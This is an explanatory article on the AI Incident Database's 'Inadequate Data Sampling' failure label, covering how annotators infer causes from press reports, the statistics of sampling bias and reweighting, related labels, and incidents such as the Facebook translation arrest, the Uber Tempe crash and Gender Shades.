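# Inadequate Data Sampling as a Technical Failure Label in the AI Incident Database

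## What is the Inadequate Data Sampling label, and how does an incident receive it?

Inadequate Data Sampling is a label in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI systems. An annotator who attaches it to an incident claims that the harm occurred partly because the data collected to train or test the system did not represent the cases it was later used on. The label could apply to a translation system trained on newspaper Arabic and then used on casual posts in dialect, or to a pedestrian detector tested only in daylight.

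The Inadequate Data Sampling label belongs to the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Annotators apply it after the incident and work mostly from press coverage, so they seldom see the data in question. Whether an incident receives the label therefore depends largely on how they draw conclusions about training data from news stories.

### The database and its incidents

The collection dates from 2019, when the AI Incident Database's creators combined lists of AI failures from Roman Yampolskiy, Catherine Olsson and Sam Yoon, according to the database's roadmap. The database launched in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

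The AI Incident Database (AIID) is partly modeled on air accident databases. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) describes how those databases file the investigators' report with the case record once an investigation ends. There is no comparable duty to investigate or disclose AI incidents, so the AIID uses documents from the popular, trade and academic press instead. Anyone can submit a report, and each numbered incident usually has several.

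McGregor originally defined an incident as a situation in which AI systems caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) now defines it more cautiously, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They also need a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. To open a record, they prefer a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company disclosure, and then independent reporting with clear sourcing.

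Atherton and McGregor warn editors that "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect, and they tell researchers not to read an incident title as a finding of technical causation. An incident therefore enters the database without an established cause, and GMF is an attempt to identify the cause.

An incident must involve a specific event. If an audit finds that a face recognition model fails more often on one group than on another, but identifies no occasion on which somebody came to harm, the guide's rules make it an "issue", a separate kind of record for hazards without a qualifying event. Some careful measurements of unrepresentative data are therefore left out of the incidents, even though a mishap reported in little detail can be included.

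### The GMF taxonomy

Pittaras and McGregor (2023), in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, set out GMF as three linked sets of labels. ("Open source" in their title means publicly reported.)

- AI System Goals cover what the system was for, such as Translation or Face Recognition.
- AI Methods and Technologies cover how its makers built it, such as Transformer Neural Network or Collaborative Filtering.
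- AI Failure Causes cover the technical reasons for the harm, such as Concept Drift or Distributional Bias. Inadequate Data Sampling belongs to this set.

The sets differ in how much an outsider can know about them. Pittaras and McGregor consider the goal nearly always known and the methods knowable in many cases, and they leave the failure causes to expert analysis. For example, a reporter who covers a mistranslation will mention that the software translates and may mention that it uses a neural network, but will rarely have information about where the training sentences came from.

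The labels within each set have no hierarchy. Neither Inadequate Data Sampling nor Distributional Bias is a subtype of the other, for example, and an annotator can attach both to an incident. Annotators tend to attach several labels. In the preprint of the paper, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) reported an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident over the first 41 incidents.

Pittaras and McGregor also left the list of labels open, so annotators can create or modify labels as they work through batches of incidents. The labels have probably changed since the paper appeared. The paper's worked example uses a label called Limited Training Data, whereas the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now shows Limited Dataset among its most common failure labels. These look like old and new names for the same label, though this is not confirmed on the page.

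GMF labels are expert opinions attached to records, and the people who contributed the taxonomy are responsible for them. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* sets this condition for every taxonomy it hosts. McGregor's founding paper had already distinguished objective facts about a report, such as its title, date and authors, from subjective classifications, whose managers need not reach a consensus with anyone else.

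### The label's description

Every GMF label is supposed to have a short name, of about one to three words, and a description of up to about 30 words that defines it precisely for annotators. The description for Inadequate Data Sampling is hard to find, although the name is public. Pittaras and McGregor give example names without their descriptions. The public GMF page defines the fields annotators fill in, not the individual labels, and Inadequate Data Sampling is not among the five failure labels it displays at either level of confidence.

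The meaning given at the start of this section is therefore an interpretation. It follows the ordinary statistical sense, in which a sample is a selection of cases from a larger population and is inadequate when it doesn't represent that population. The official 30-word definition could be narrower, covering only training data, for instance. It could also be wider and include samples that are too small, in which case the label would overlap heavily with Limited Dataset. Anyone who counts incidents under the label should first establish which definition applies, because it changes what the count means.

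### From a news story to a cause

Pittaras and McGregor explain their procedure with incident 72. In October 2017, a Palestinian man who worked at a construction site in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank posted a photograph of himself in front of a bulldozer with the words "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* (2017). Civilians complained to the police, who knew of earlier attacks with bulldozers and arrested him. They released him after several hours. The AI Incident Database's *Palestinian Facebook users* page lists 26 reports on the incident. Its summary, which is based on press accounts, gives the Hebrew as "hurt them".

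The annotator first takes the goal, Translation, directly from the reports. The annotator then looks up past incidents with the same goal and finds incident 59, in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and incident 216, in which a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. From these incidents, the annotator learns what kinds of system are used for translation and how they have failed.

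The annotators next label the methods. One of the reports mentions that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation that August, with convolutional and recurrent networks, which supports the label Neural Network. The annotators also chose Distributional Learning, which broadly means learning about words from the contexts in which they occur, based on what specialists know about translation models in general. The methods then serve as a second search key, which changes the pool of comparable incidents.

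The annotator then turns to failure causes. In Pittaras and McGregor's notation, the failure label *F* depends on the incident's text (*I*), the goal (*G*), the methods (*M*), the failure labels on comparable past incidents (*F*<sub>H</sub>) and the knowledge of the technical community (*T*). The notation resembles conditional probability, but it is shorthand for what the annotator should weigh, and nobody calculates a probability. These inputs include the system's training data, its test results or its developer's account of the fault only if a report contains them.

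For incident 72, the annotators used a passage from a report in the AI Incident Database that described Arabic as particularly hard for machine translation because it has many dialects. They also drew on general knowledge that translation is worse for languages with few resources and that machine learning systems pick up biases. On this basis, they assigned the labels Distributional Bias and Limited Training Data.

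The published diagram leaves out the annotators' comments, so their reasoning in the last step has to be partly reconstructed. They probably chose Limited Training Data because of the dialects. Written Arabic is plentiful, but parallel text (the same sentences in two languages) is much scarcer for a spoken dialect than for the formal language. They seem to have inferred Distributional Bias from the translation method and earlier incidents. A network that learns from patterns of word use will reproduce any skew in those patterns, as the Google Translate incident clearly showed. Both labels are reasonable guesses, but neither depends on any fact about the text that Facebook used.

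For each label, the annotator must provide one or more snippets, which are passages from the reports that justify the choice, and a level of confidence. The AI Incident Database's GMF page defines a *known* technical failure as one that "almost certainly contributes" to the system's failure, and a *potential* technical failure as one that "probably contributes" to it. Neither phrase is tied to a percentage. Both definitions require only that the technical failure contribute, so even when it is *known*, there may be other causes. There is no level for a cause that an annotator considered and ruled out, so a missing label doesn't show that the cause was absent.

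The last element is a written rationale. Pittaras and McGregor ask for enough reasoning for another annotator to see how the decision was made, especially when the label required outside knowledge and substantial intellectual work. The GMF page has a looser standard, under which annotators add comments "if needed". For Inadequate Data Sampling, the rationale is usually the most informative part, since a newspaper snippet is unlikely to describe a sampling procedure.

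The AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* page, about underperforming robots in a Tesla factory, lists GMF among the taxonomies applied to the incident but displays classifications only from the other taxonomies. Readers can find the GMF labels by filtering incidents by label in the site's Discover application or by downloading the complete database.

### What Inadequate Data Sampling would have needed

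The two labels on incident 72 are close to Inadequate Data Sampling but don't mean the same thing. A dataset's size doesn't determine whether it is representative. A specialist can know that a dialect has little parallel text without knowing what data Facebook used, but whether the sampling was inadequate depends on which sentences Facebook collected and which it left out.

To support the label, an annotator would first want a description of the target population, meaning all the cases the deployed system would have to handle. For this system, that is the Arabic people post on Facebook, broken down by dialect, spelling and formality. The annotator would then need to know where the training and test sentences came from and how the engineers chose them. If Palestinian Arabic made up a sizable share of the posts but almost none of the sentences, the sample was inadequate.

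Even that would show only a flaw in the data. The label is about a cause of the harm, so evidence also has to connect the flaw to this particular error. It would help to know whether the system did markedly worse on casual dialect greetings than on formal text of similar difficulty. Retraining the same architecture on a more representative sample would be a stronger test. If the new model translated the man's post correctly, sampling would be hard to dismiss as a contributor. The test data is worth checking separately, since a test set without any dialect posts could have hidden the weakness until release.

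The press coverage offers little of this information. Quartz traces the history of Facebook's translation software, from Microsoft's Bing in 2011 to the neural system of August 2017, but doesn't mention the training data. In a statement that Aiden Pink quoted in the Forward, Facebook admitted an error, apologized, and mentioned unspecified steps to address it, but gave no cause.

Some of the reporting suggests a cause other than inadequate sampling. Quartz, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reported that Arabic speakers said the transliteration Facebook used was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". This suggests that the system confused similar forms, which can happen even when the training data is well chosen. Google Translate also mistranslated the phrase, as "become them", probably because the Arabic for "morning" literally means something like "day becoming".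 The two failures might mean that the greeting is hard for any such system, or equally that both companies trained on similar text with the same gap. The coverage doesn't show which explanation is right.

An annotator could still have argued for Inadequate Data Sampling at the *potential* level by reasoning that large translation systems commonly learn from formal text and that this one probably did too. GMF permits that kind of reasoning, and Limited Training Data rests on something similar. But the claim must be probable, and a general remark about Arabic dialects is not enough to show that a claim about one company's collection methods is. A statement from a Facebook engineer that the training text was mostly news would have been enough for *potential*. For *known*, the annotator would need the composition of the data and some evidence that it produced the error, which tends to come from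 an investigation or a disclosure by the developer.

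## How does inadequate sampling differ from limited data, distribution shift and bias?

Suppose a company builds software to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It trains and tests the software on images from a hospital archive, but the software then does badly on the wards. The archive may have been too small, out of date or full of wrong diagnoses. Or it may have held plenty of recent, correctly diagnosed images that were unlike those from the wards. Only this last fault is inadequate sampling in the statistical sense. The GMF taxonomy has other labels for most of the other faults.

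### Sampling bias

Statisticians describe the fault with a selection variable, *S*. Each case in the target population has an input *x* (here an X-ray) and a correct answer *y* (pneumonia or not). *S* is 1 if the case ended up in the collected data and 0 if it didn't. The system meets cases from the distribution p(x, y), but its developers see only p(x, y | S = 1), the distribution among the selected cases. A short formula links the two:

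p(x, y | S = 1) = p(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1)

If every case has the same chance of selection, the two probabilities on the right cancel out and the sample is representative, apart from random variation. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020), a paper on cheaper ways to test models, defines selection as biased when its probability depends on *x* or *y*.

When the probability of selection depends on *x* alone, the result is covariate shift. The mix of inputs differs between the sample and use, but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits the concept to Shimodaira (2000) and lists two common origins, biased selection and data gathered for generic use.

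Selection that depends on *y* is worse because it also changes the answers. Suppose the hospital archived every X-ray that showed pneumonia but only one in ten of the others. A faint shadow that means pneumonia half the time on the wards would mean it about 91% of the time in the archive. Software that learned the archive perfectly would still give far too many false alarms.

Sampling can under-represent a group of cases by giving it a lower chance of selection than the rest, or omit it by giving it no chance at all. A subtler problem is that two features may always occur together in the sample. Suppose nurses use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. If every portable image in the archive shows pneumonia and every image from a fixed machine shows healthy lungs, software can get a perfect score by recognizing the machine. The archive has many portable images and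 many images of healthy lungs, but no portable images of healthy lungs, so the software can't learn from it which feature matters.

Waterbirds, a standard dataset of bird pictures, has a milder version of this problem. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its waterbirds appear more often against water than against land, so the background partly reveals the species. The paper also points out that *N* two-valued attributes define 2<sup>N</sup> subgroups. Ten attributes give 1,024 subgroups, and developers who check one attribute at a time can easily miss the empty ones. The *Performance* list of flaws in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) puts such spurious correlations under "data entanglement", separate from drift and missing features.

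### A worked example

Suppose the X-ray software misreads 1% of images from fixed machines (group A) and 20% of images from portable machines (group B). The test set is 95% A and 5% B, but the images from the wards are 70% A and 30% B.

- Error on the test set: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%
- Error in use: 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%

The software is the same in both lines. It makes more than three times as many errors on the wards only because the mix of images differs.

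More data collected in the same way won't close the gap. With 1,000 test images, the measured error will usually fall between about 1.1% and 2.8%. With 100,000 images, the range shrinks to roughly 1.9% to 2.0%, so the developers become more confident in an incorrect error rate.

The skewed test can also lead them to choose the wrong model. A second version might err on 2% of A and 5% of B. It would err on 2.15% of the test set, slightly more than the first version, but on the wards it would err on only 2.9% of images, fewer than the first version would. *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011), which concerns the classification of variable stars, warns of this effect in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold back part of the training data for testing. The part they hold back has the same skew as the rest, so the error estimate is biased and they choose models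 badly.

If the developers know the mix on the wards, they can reweight the test to match it. Each A image counts as 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74 of a case, and each B image counts as 0.30/0.05, or 6 cases. The weighted error is then 0.95 × (0.70/0.95) × 1% + 0.05 × (0.30/0.05) × 20%, or 6.7%.

In terms of the selection variable, the weight is P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, y), the inverse of the selection effect in the formula for the biased sample. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that a case with little chance of selection has to represent similar, unselected cases. Developers can also use these weights in training, by multiplying the loss on each example by its weight. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyzes how errors in the estimated weights affect the resulting model's accuracy. Such errors also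 distort test results. For example, developers who believed that only 20% of ward images were portable would calculate an error of 4.8% instead of 6.7%.

Even with the right weights, the corrected estimate is imprecise. A test set of 1,000 images has only 50 from portable machines, on which the software should make about 10 errors. If it made 5, the corrected estimate would be about 3.7%, and if it made 15, about 9.7%. A representative test set of the same size would have 300 portable images and a margin of error less than half as wide. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports more generally that errors from reweighting can become excessively large when the selection bias is strong. In training, reweighting reduces bias but makes the model's estimated parameters more variable.

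A few portable images in the test set would therefore be a weak safeguard. Lanus, Lee and colleagues point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that many faults in traditional software are deterministic, so a tester finds them if the triggering combination of inputs appears just once. But a model that gets 20% of portable images wrong would still get five in a row right about a third of the time.

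Reweighting fails if the test set has no portable images, because the weight for B would be 0.30 divided by zero. The method requires every kind of case in the target population to have some chance of selection. From a 1% error on fixed machines, the developers could deduce only that the error on the wards is between 0.7%, if the software is perfect on portable images, and 30.7%, if it is always wrong on them. They would have to collect portable images to learn more. The variable-star paper likewise favors active learning, in which the model helps researchers choose which new cases to label, over reweighting the cases they already have.

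The correction can also go wrong less obviously, because weighting by machine type assumes that the 50 portable images are typical of portable images on the wards. If the hospital had archived only the sharp ones, the true error on B would probably be above 20%, and weighting by machine type would not reveal it.

### How the training mix affects errors

The example holds each group's error rate fixed, which is reasonable for a test set. But the mix of groups in training data can change those error rates, and researchers have found that the size of this effect varies widely.

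*Representation Matters* (2021) treated dataset design as part of the learning procedure and related each group's error to the number of training cases, both from that group and overall. The best allocation of cases among groups differed between tasks and was not always even.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They fine-tuned (further trained) image and text models on 11 versions of each dataset, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the total number of cases the same. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

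The obvious explanations didn't predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the initial chest X-ray data, yet adding more of them brought no improvement. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how differently the original model represents the groups internally. If it represents older and younger patients similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. Their mathematical result covers only retraining the last layer of a model, and a system trained from scratch has no earlier training to rely on.

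Pan and colleagues reached a compatible result from theory. They modeled four groups, defined by the correct label and one other feature, and calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier after training on each of 117,649 mixes of the groups. An even mix gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups. A tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%, including some that were far from even, but the rest did worse, so the mix still mattered. The model assumes idealized, normally distributed features, though in experiments on real images and text, several mixes also did about as well as the even one.

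An even sample also differs from a representative one. For the X-ray software, a representative sample would be 70% fixed and 30% portable images, while an even sample would be half of each. The representative sample gives the right estimate of overall error, but the even one may be better for measuring the software's error on portable images.

For an annotator, these studies mean that a gap in the training data is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system can perform well on a group that is missing from the data.

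### The neighboring GMF labels

As the official descriptions are hard to find, this table follows the labels' names and ordinary technical usage.

| Label | What is wrong | Would more data collected the same way help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate Data Sampling | The selection of cases makes the data unlike the target population | No |
| Limited Dataset | There are too few cases | Yes |
| Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | The records lack a variable that matters | No |
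| Concept Drift | The right answer for a given input has changed since collection | Only if the new data date from after the change |
| Distributional Bias | The data contain skewed patterns, which the model learns | No |
| Generalization Failure | The system does badly on new cases | It depends on the cause |

Limited Dataset and Inadequate Data Sampling are easy to tell apart in extreme cases. A random sample of 100 ward X-rays would be roughly representative but much too small. An archive of a million images with 5% from portable machines would be skewed but would still contain 50,000 portable images, probably enough to learn from. The labels overlap in less extreme cases. If a developer has 1,000 images and only 50 are from portable machines, both labels can fairly apply, because there are too few portable images and the selection was skewed.

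Incomplete Data Attribute Capture concerns what the records contain about each case, whereas sampling concerns which cases have records. If doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from a patient's temperature and the software receives only the image, adding more patients won't supply the temperature. A missing attribute can also hide a sampling fault. If the archive doesn't record which machine took each image, the developers can't calculate a separate error rate for images from portable machines or reweight them.

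Concept Drift occurs when the correct answer for an input changes after the data are collected. Suppose the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, so that the same image now calls for a different answer. The archive may still have been representative when the developers collected it. Terminology varies. AVID defines concept drift as a change in the distribution of outputs or labels, and uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs.

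A change in the inputs alone is harder to classify. If the hospital bought its portable machines after the developers had finished collecting data, the mix of images would shift while the right diagnosis for each image stayed the same. This is covariate shift, a form of distribution shift, but it is neither Concept Drift in the usual sense nor a mistake in the original sampling. Inadequate Data Sampling would be a fair label if the hospital had already planned to use portable machines and the developers knew it, because the target population would have included those images from the start.

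Generalization Failure describes a symptom that can result from bad sampling, drift, or a model memorizing its training cases instead of learning a general pattern. It is much easier to recognize from a news story than a sampling problem, since a reporter can see that a system failed in the field without knowing anything about its data. This may be why it is the most common *known* failure label, with 68 incidents, while Limited Dataset and Incomplete Data Attribute Capture reach the top five only among *potential* failures. An annotator who can identify the symptom but not the cause could reasonably assign only Generalization Failure.

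Pittaras and McGregor, who created the taxonomy, expected several faults to act together. They give the example of a system with Distributional Bias that nobody can properly diagnose or fix because of another fault, Lack of Transparency.

Distributional Bias is the hardest label to separate from Inadequate Data Sampling, because its name could cover any skewed distribution, including a skewed sample's. The annotators of the Facebook translation incident seem to have used it more narrowly, for skewed patterns that a model picks up from text. In that sense, Distributional Bias can occur without a sampling fault. Suppose the hospital hands over every X-ray it has ever taken, but its doctors have long overlooked pneumonia in women. Software that learns from their diagnoses will tend to overlook it too, even though every patient had the same chance of selection.

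The research organization MITRE describes a real health-care system with a similar problem. The system was designed to cut costs, so it focused on the more expensive group of patients and offered more care to white patients as a result. A complete record of every patient would have contained the same pattern, because the difference was in the costs themselves. Fixing it would have required a better measure of who needed care.

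Inadequate sampling alone may also produce an unfair outcome. If portable machines mostly serve poorer patients, the 20% error rate falls mainly on them, even if every diagnosis in the archive is correct. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify why an incident occurred, such as GMF, from those that classify the harm it caused, such as CSET's. Under that division, an unfair outcome justifies Distributional Bias only if the annotator has a reason to think that skewed patterns in the data helped to produce it.

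## Which incidents show harm from unrepresentative training or test data?

The AI Incident Database's public incident pages don't confirm that any particular incident carries the Inadequate Data Sampling label. The pages for *Incident 4*, on a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber, and *Incident 143*, on content moderation in Balkan languages, list GMF among their taxonomies but display no GMF labels. The *Incident 16* page, on Google Photos tagging Black people as gorillas, displays a GMF snippet, but it supports the goal Image Tagging, not a failure cause. The Facebook translation incident, which Pittaras and McGregor used as their worked example, has other labels.

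The published totals imply that at most 51 incidents have the Inadequate Data Sampling label. On the AI Incident Database's GMF page, the fifth most common failure label has 36 incidents at the *known* level and 15 at the *potential* level, and Inadequate Data Sampling is outside the top five at both. The true number could be far smaller. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted only 188 incidents with any GMF labels.

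The following incidents are therefore illustrations, not confirmed uses of the label.

### A beauty contest with one dark-skinned winner

In 2016, the company Youth Laboratories ran Beauty.AI, an international beauty contest in which software picked the winners from photographs. The algorithms were supposed to judge objective features such as facial symmetry and wrinkles. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, a handful were Asian and one had dark skin, according to an account on Haverford College's website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 49* record lists nine reports, including Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016).

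Unusually, the developer talked about the data. Elite Daily reported that Konstantin Kiselev, the company's chief technology officer, said its database had many more white people than, for example, Indian people, and that "it's possible that our algorithm was biased" as a result. Kiselev was in a position to know, and he disclosed much more than Facebook did about its translation system.

Kiselev gave no proportions, though, and "possible" is weaker than the "probably" that GMF requires for a *potential* label. An annotator could use general knowledge about how image models learn to justify "probably". A stronger case would need an experiment, such as retraining the software on a more balanced set of photos and running the contest again.

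Most entrants were white, which could also explain some of the result. If skin color had no effect on the judging, at most one of the 44 winners would have dark skin about a third of the time if 5% of entrants did, about 6% of the time if 10% did, and less than 0.1% of the time if 20% did. According to Haverford's account, many people of color entered, which makes chance less plausible, but "many" could mean any of these percentages. The reported number of entrants also varies, from roughly 6,000 in Haverford's account to over 600,000 in Elite Daily's.

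Even if the judging did favor light skin, the database's composition may not be the reason. If people had rated the training photos for attractiveness and tended to prefer lighter skin, the software would have learned that preference even from a balanced database, which would be closer to Distributional Bias than to Inadequate Data Sampling.

Google Photos is a similar case with less information about the data. In 2015, a Black software developer found that the app had filed photos of him and a friend in an album called "Gorillas". According to press reports on the incident page, Google responded by blocking the words for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys. In 2023, the New York Times reported that the app still couldn't find gorillas. Blocking these words prevents the error whatever its cause, so the fix doesn't show whether the sampling was at fault. If Google had instead retrained the model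 on more photos of Black people and the error had disappeared, that would have been good evidence of a sampling fault.

### Face recognition in British policing

In December 2025, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, disclosed test results for the face recognition software that police use to search their national database. False positives, in which the software proposes the wrong person, were significantly more likely for Black and Asian people than for white people, and especially likely for Black women. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1305* page summarizes these results but doesn't give error rates by group. The incident has no GMF labels, only machine-assigned classifications from a taxonomy of AI risks developed at MIT.

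The incident page has no information about the training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that commercial developers don't generally give details of their training sets. Academic datasets are easier to inspect. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, contains ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Celebrity photos differ from surveillance stills in lighting, angle and sharpness, as well as in whose faces they show. If a model was trained on celebrity photos, police images could therefore differ from its training data in ways that have nothing to do with race.

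The tests are good evidence that the software performed unequally, but they don't show why. The Federation of American Scientists names unbalanced training data as one cause of such gaps and recommends adding images of under-represented groups. It expects some of the gap to remain even then, because other contributing factors are harder to control. Researchers don't yet know which aspects of appearance account for the differences. An annotator can reasonably suspect a sampling fault in the British system, but confirming it would take the developer's data and a retraining test.

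The software's settings could also explain the size of the gap. According to the Guardian, the Home Office admitted to the higher error rates "on some settings". Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the scores for photos of two different people are normally distributed with the same spread in groups A and B, but the average is half a standard deviation higher in group B. The table shows how often the software would then declare a false match.

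| Cutoff, in standard deviations above group A's average | False matches per million comparisons, group A | False matches per million comparisons, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 6,210 |
| 4 | 32 | 233 |

Both rows use the same model and training data, but the higher cutoff removes about 96% of group B's false matches. Group B still has the higher false match rate, and the relative gap between the groups grows. The cutoff can therefore determine how many people the software wrongly flags, but the difference in scores between the groups still needs an explanation.

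A higher cutoff also misses more correct matches, so police have a reason to prefer a lower one. The Guardian reported that police forces had successfully lobbied to use a system with known biases after complaining that another version produced fewer potential suspects. If the versions differed in their cutoff, part of the harm came from a decision that police and officials made with the test results available to them.

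American cases show that harm can depend heavily on how people use face recognition. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after software matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid deployed face recognition mainly in disproportionately non-white communities, so non-white customers would have suffered more of the false matches even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. US regulators noted that the software also had higher false-positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

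### Moderation in Balkan languages

In Incident 143, Facebook's and Twitter's automated moderation reportedly failed to enforce the platforms' rules properly in languages with few speakers, including Balkan languages. The incident's only source is a February 2021 Balkan Insight report, which includes a survey by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. About 57% of respondents who had reported hate speech said the platform had told them the post or account broke its rules.

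This figure doesn't measure the software's error rate, because some of the reported posts may have been within the rules, human moderators may have made some of the decisions, and the survey excludes hateful posts that nobody reported. Without a matching figure for English, it also doesn't show that Balkan users got worse service.

The incident page doesn't describe the training data. It attributes the failure to too little investment in human moderators and to the difficulty of designing AI for these languages, and presents both as allegations. An annotator might plausibly infer that the companies trained their software mostly on larger languages, but that doesn't necessarily mean they sampled badly.

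A representative sample could produce the same failure. Suppose one post in 2,000 on a platform is in Macedonian and 1% of those posts are hate speech. A representative sample of a million posts would contain 500 Macedonian posts, about five of them hate speech. A classifier is unlikely to learn much from five examples. Limited Dataset would be the better label, and the remedy would be to collect far more Macedonian posts than a representative sample would contain.

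The Inadequate Data Sampling label would fit better if the companies had left Macedonian out of their training data or had collected only formal news text in it. The companies could show whether either happened by publishing the number and sources of training posts in each language. Staffing would still be another possible explanation, because enough Macedonian-speaking moderators can catch many of the posts that a company's software misses.

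### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour. Its software detected her but classified her at different moments as a car, a bicycle and an unknown object, and predicted the collision too late. According to police, the safety driver had been streaming a television show until about the time of the crash.

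One online catalogue of AI failures attributes the Uber crash to training data that showed pedestrians only on crosswalks, and says that Uber neither trained nor tested the system on jaywalkers. If so, this would be a clear case of inadequate sampling, because people also cross elsewhere. But the catalogue gives no counts and doesn't describe the dataset. It also attributes a Tesla's collision with a tractor-trailer to a shortage of "small obstacles" in the training data, in nearly the same words it uses for a security robot that ran into a toddler. Somebody probably copied the explanation from one entry to the other, so the catalogue is weak evidence about what was in Uber's data.

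The official investigation points more clearly to the car's design. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported on more than 400 pages of documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The documents described safety and design lapses, and showed that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers. In 2018, the press had already reported that Uber itself found the likely cause to be the software that decides how the car responds to objects it detects.

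A fault of this kind can cause a crash even if the training data is excellent. The car had to recognize an object, track its movement, predict its path and decide whether to brake. Because the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg, it couldn't track where she was heading. In an emergency, it also waited one second before braking, to hand control to the driver. At 39 miles per hour, the car travels about 57 feet (17 meters) in that time. Uber had disabled the vehicle's built-in emergency braking because it conflicted with the autonomous system.

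Unrepresentative data could still have contributed. A model trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads might well have alternated between classifications as this one did. Engineers could test this by replaying the car's sensor recordings through two modified systems. The first would use a classifier retrained on more people crossing away from crosswalks, and the second would use the original classifier but keep track of an object's movement when its classification changed. If only the second stopped in time, sampling would be an unlikely cause. If either change alone was enough, both faults would have contributed.

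The case for a fault in the test data is somewhat stronger, although this too is an inference. A team that leaves jaywalkers out of its requirements has little reason to test for them, and realistic jaywalking tests would probably have exposed the problem whether it lay in the classifier or the braking logic. If this inference is right, Uber defined the target population too narrowly and based both the design and the tests on that definition. The safety driver's distraction was also a cause, and no change to the data would have prevented it.

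### Gender Shades and unrepresentative benchmarks

The best-known study of unrepresentative test data is Gender Shades, from 2018. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had found that several face-analysis programs either failed to detect her face in photos or consistently got her gender wrong. The World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018) describes the test she designed in response. She assembled more than 1,200 images in which women and people with dark skin were much better represented than in benchmarks, the standard datasets developers use to measure and compare their systems. A dermatologic surgeon helped her grade each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark.

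She then ran three commercial systems on the images and checked whether they classified each person's gender correctly. The World Economic Forum reports that all three made more errors on women than on men, and more on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people. A benchmark made up mostly of lighter-skinned men would have hidden most of these errors, like the skewed X-ray test set.

Gender Shades is much stronger evidence about test data than about training data. Buolamwini changed the composition of the test and measured the results by group. She did not retrain the companies' models on different images, so the study can't show how much of the gap between groups came from their training sets. As an audit, it would count as an issue rather than an incident in the AI Incident Database.

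In a related case, *Incident 87*, people were trying to use a service, the UK government's online passport photo checker. A BBC investigation found that darker-skinned women were more than twice as likely as lighter-skinned men to be told their photos failed the rules. Elaine Owusu, a Black student, said she was wrongly told that her mouth looked open. An unrepresentative test set might have hidden the problem before release, but the different failure rates don't establish that. Differences in lighting or background between the groups' photos could also explain some of the gap.

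Later tests of face recognition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology show large gains over time, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and systems may now make only about one error in 1,000 attempts under good conditions. The systems still do worse on women than on men and on Black people than on white people, and many do worse on East Asian people than on white Americans. These tests mostly measure whether software can match two photos of the same person rather than classify gender, so they don't show directly whether the three systems in Gender Shades improved.

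The choice of groups also affects what an audit can find. Buolamwini grouped people by skin tone, whereas the British police tests used ethnicity. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Black and white people can differ in facial structure as well as skin color, and that most studies compare only a few broad categories. Nobody knows, for example, whether the software performs differently on Vietnamese and Korean people. A test set with the right share of East Asian faces could still contain almost no Vietnamese ones.

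## How far can the label be trusted as a statement of cause?

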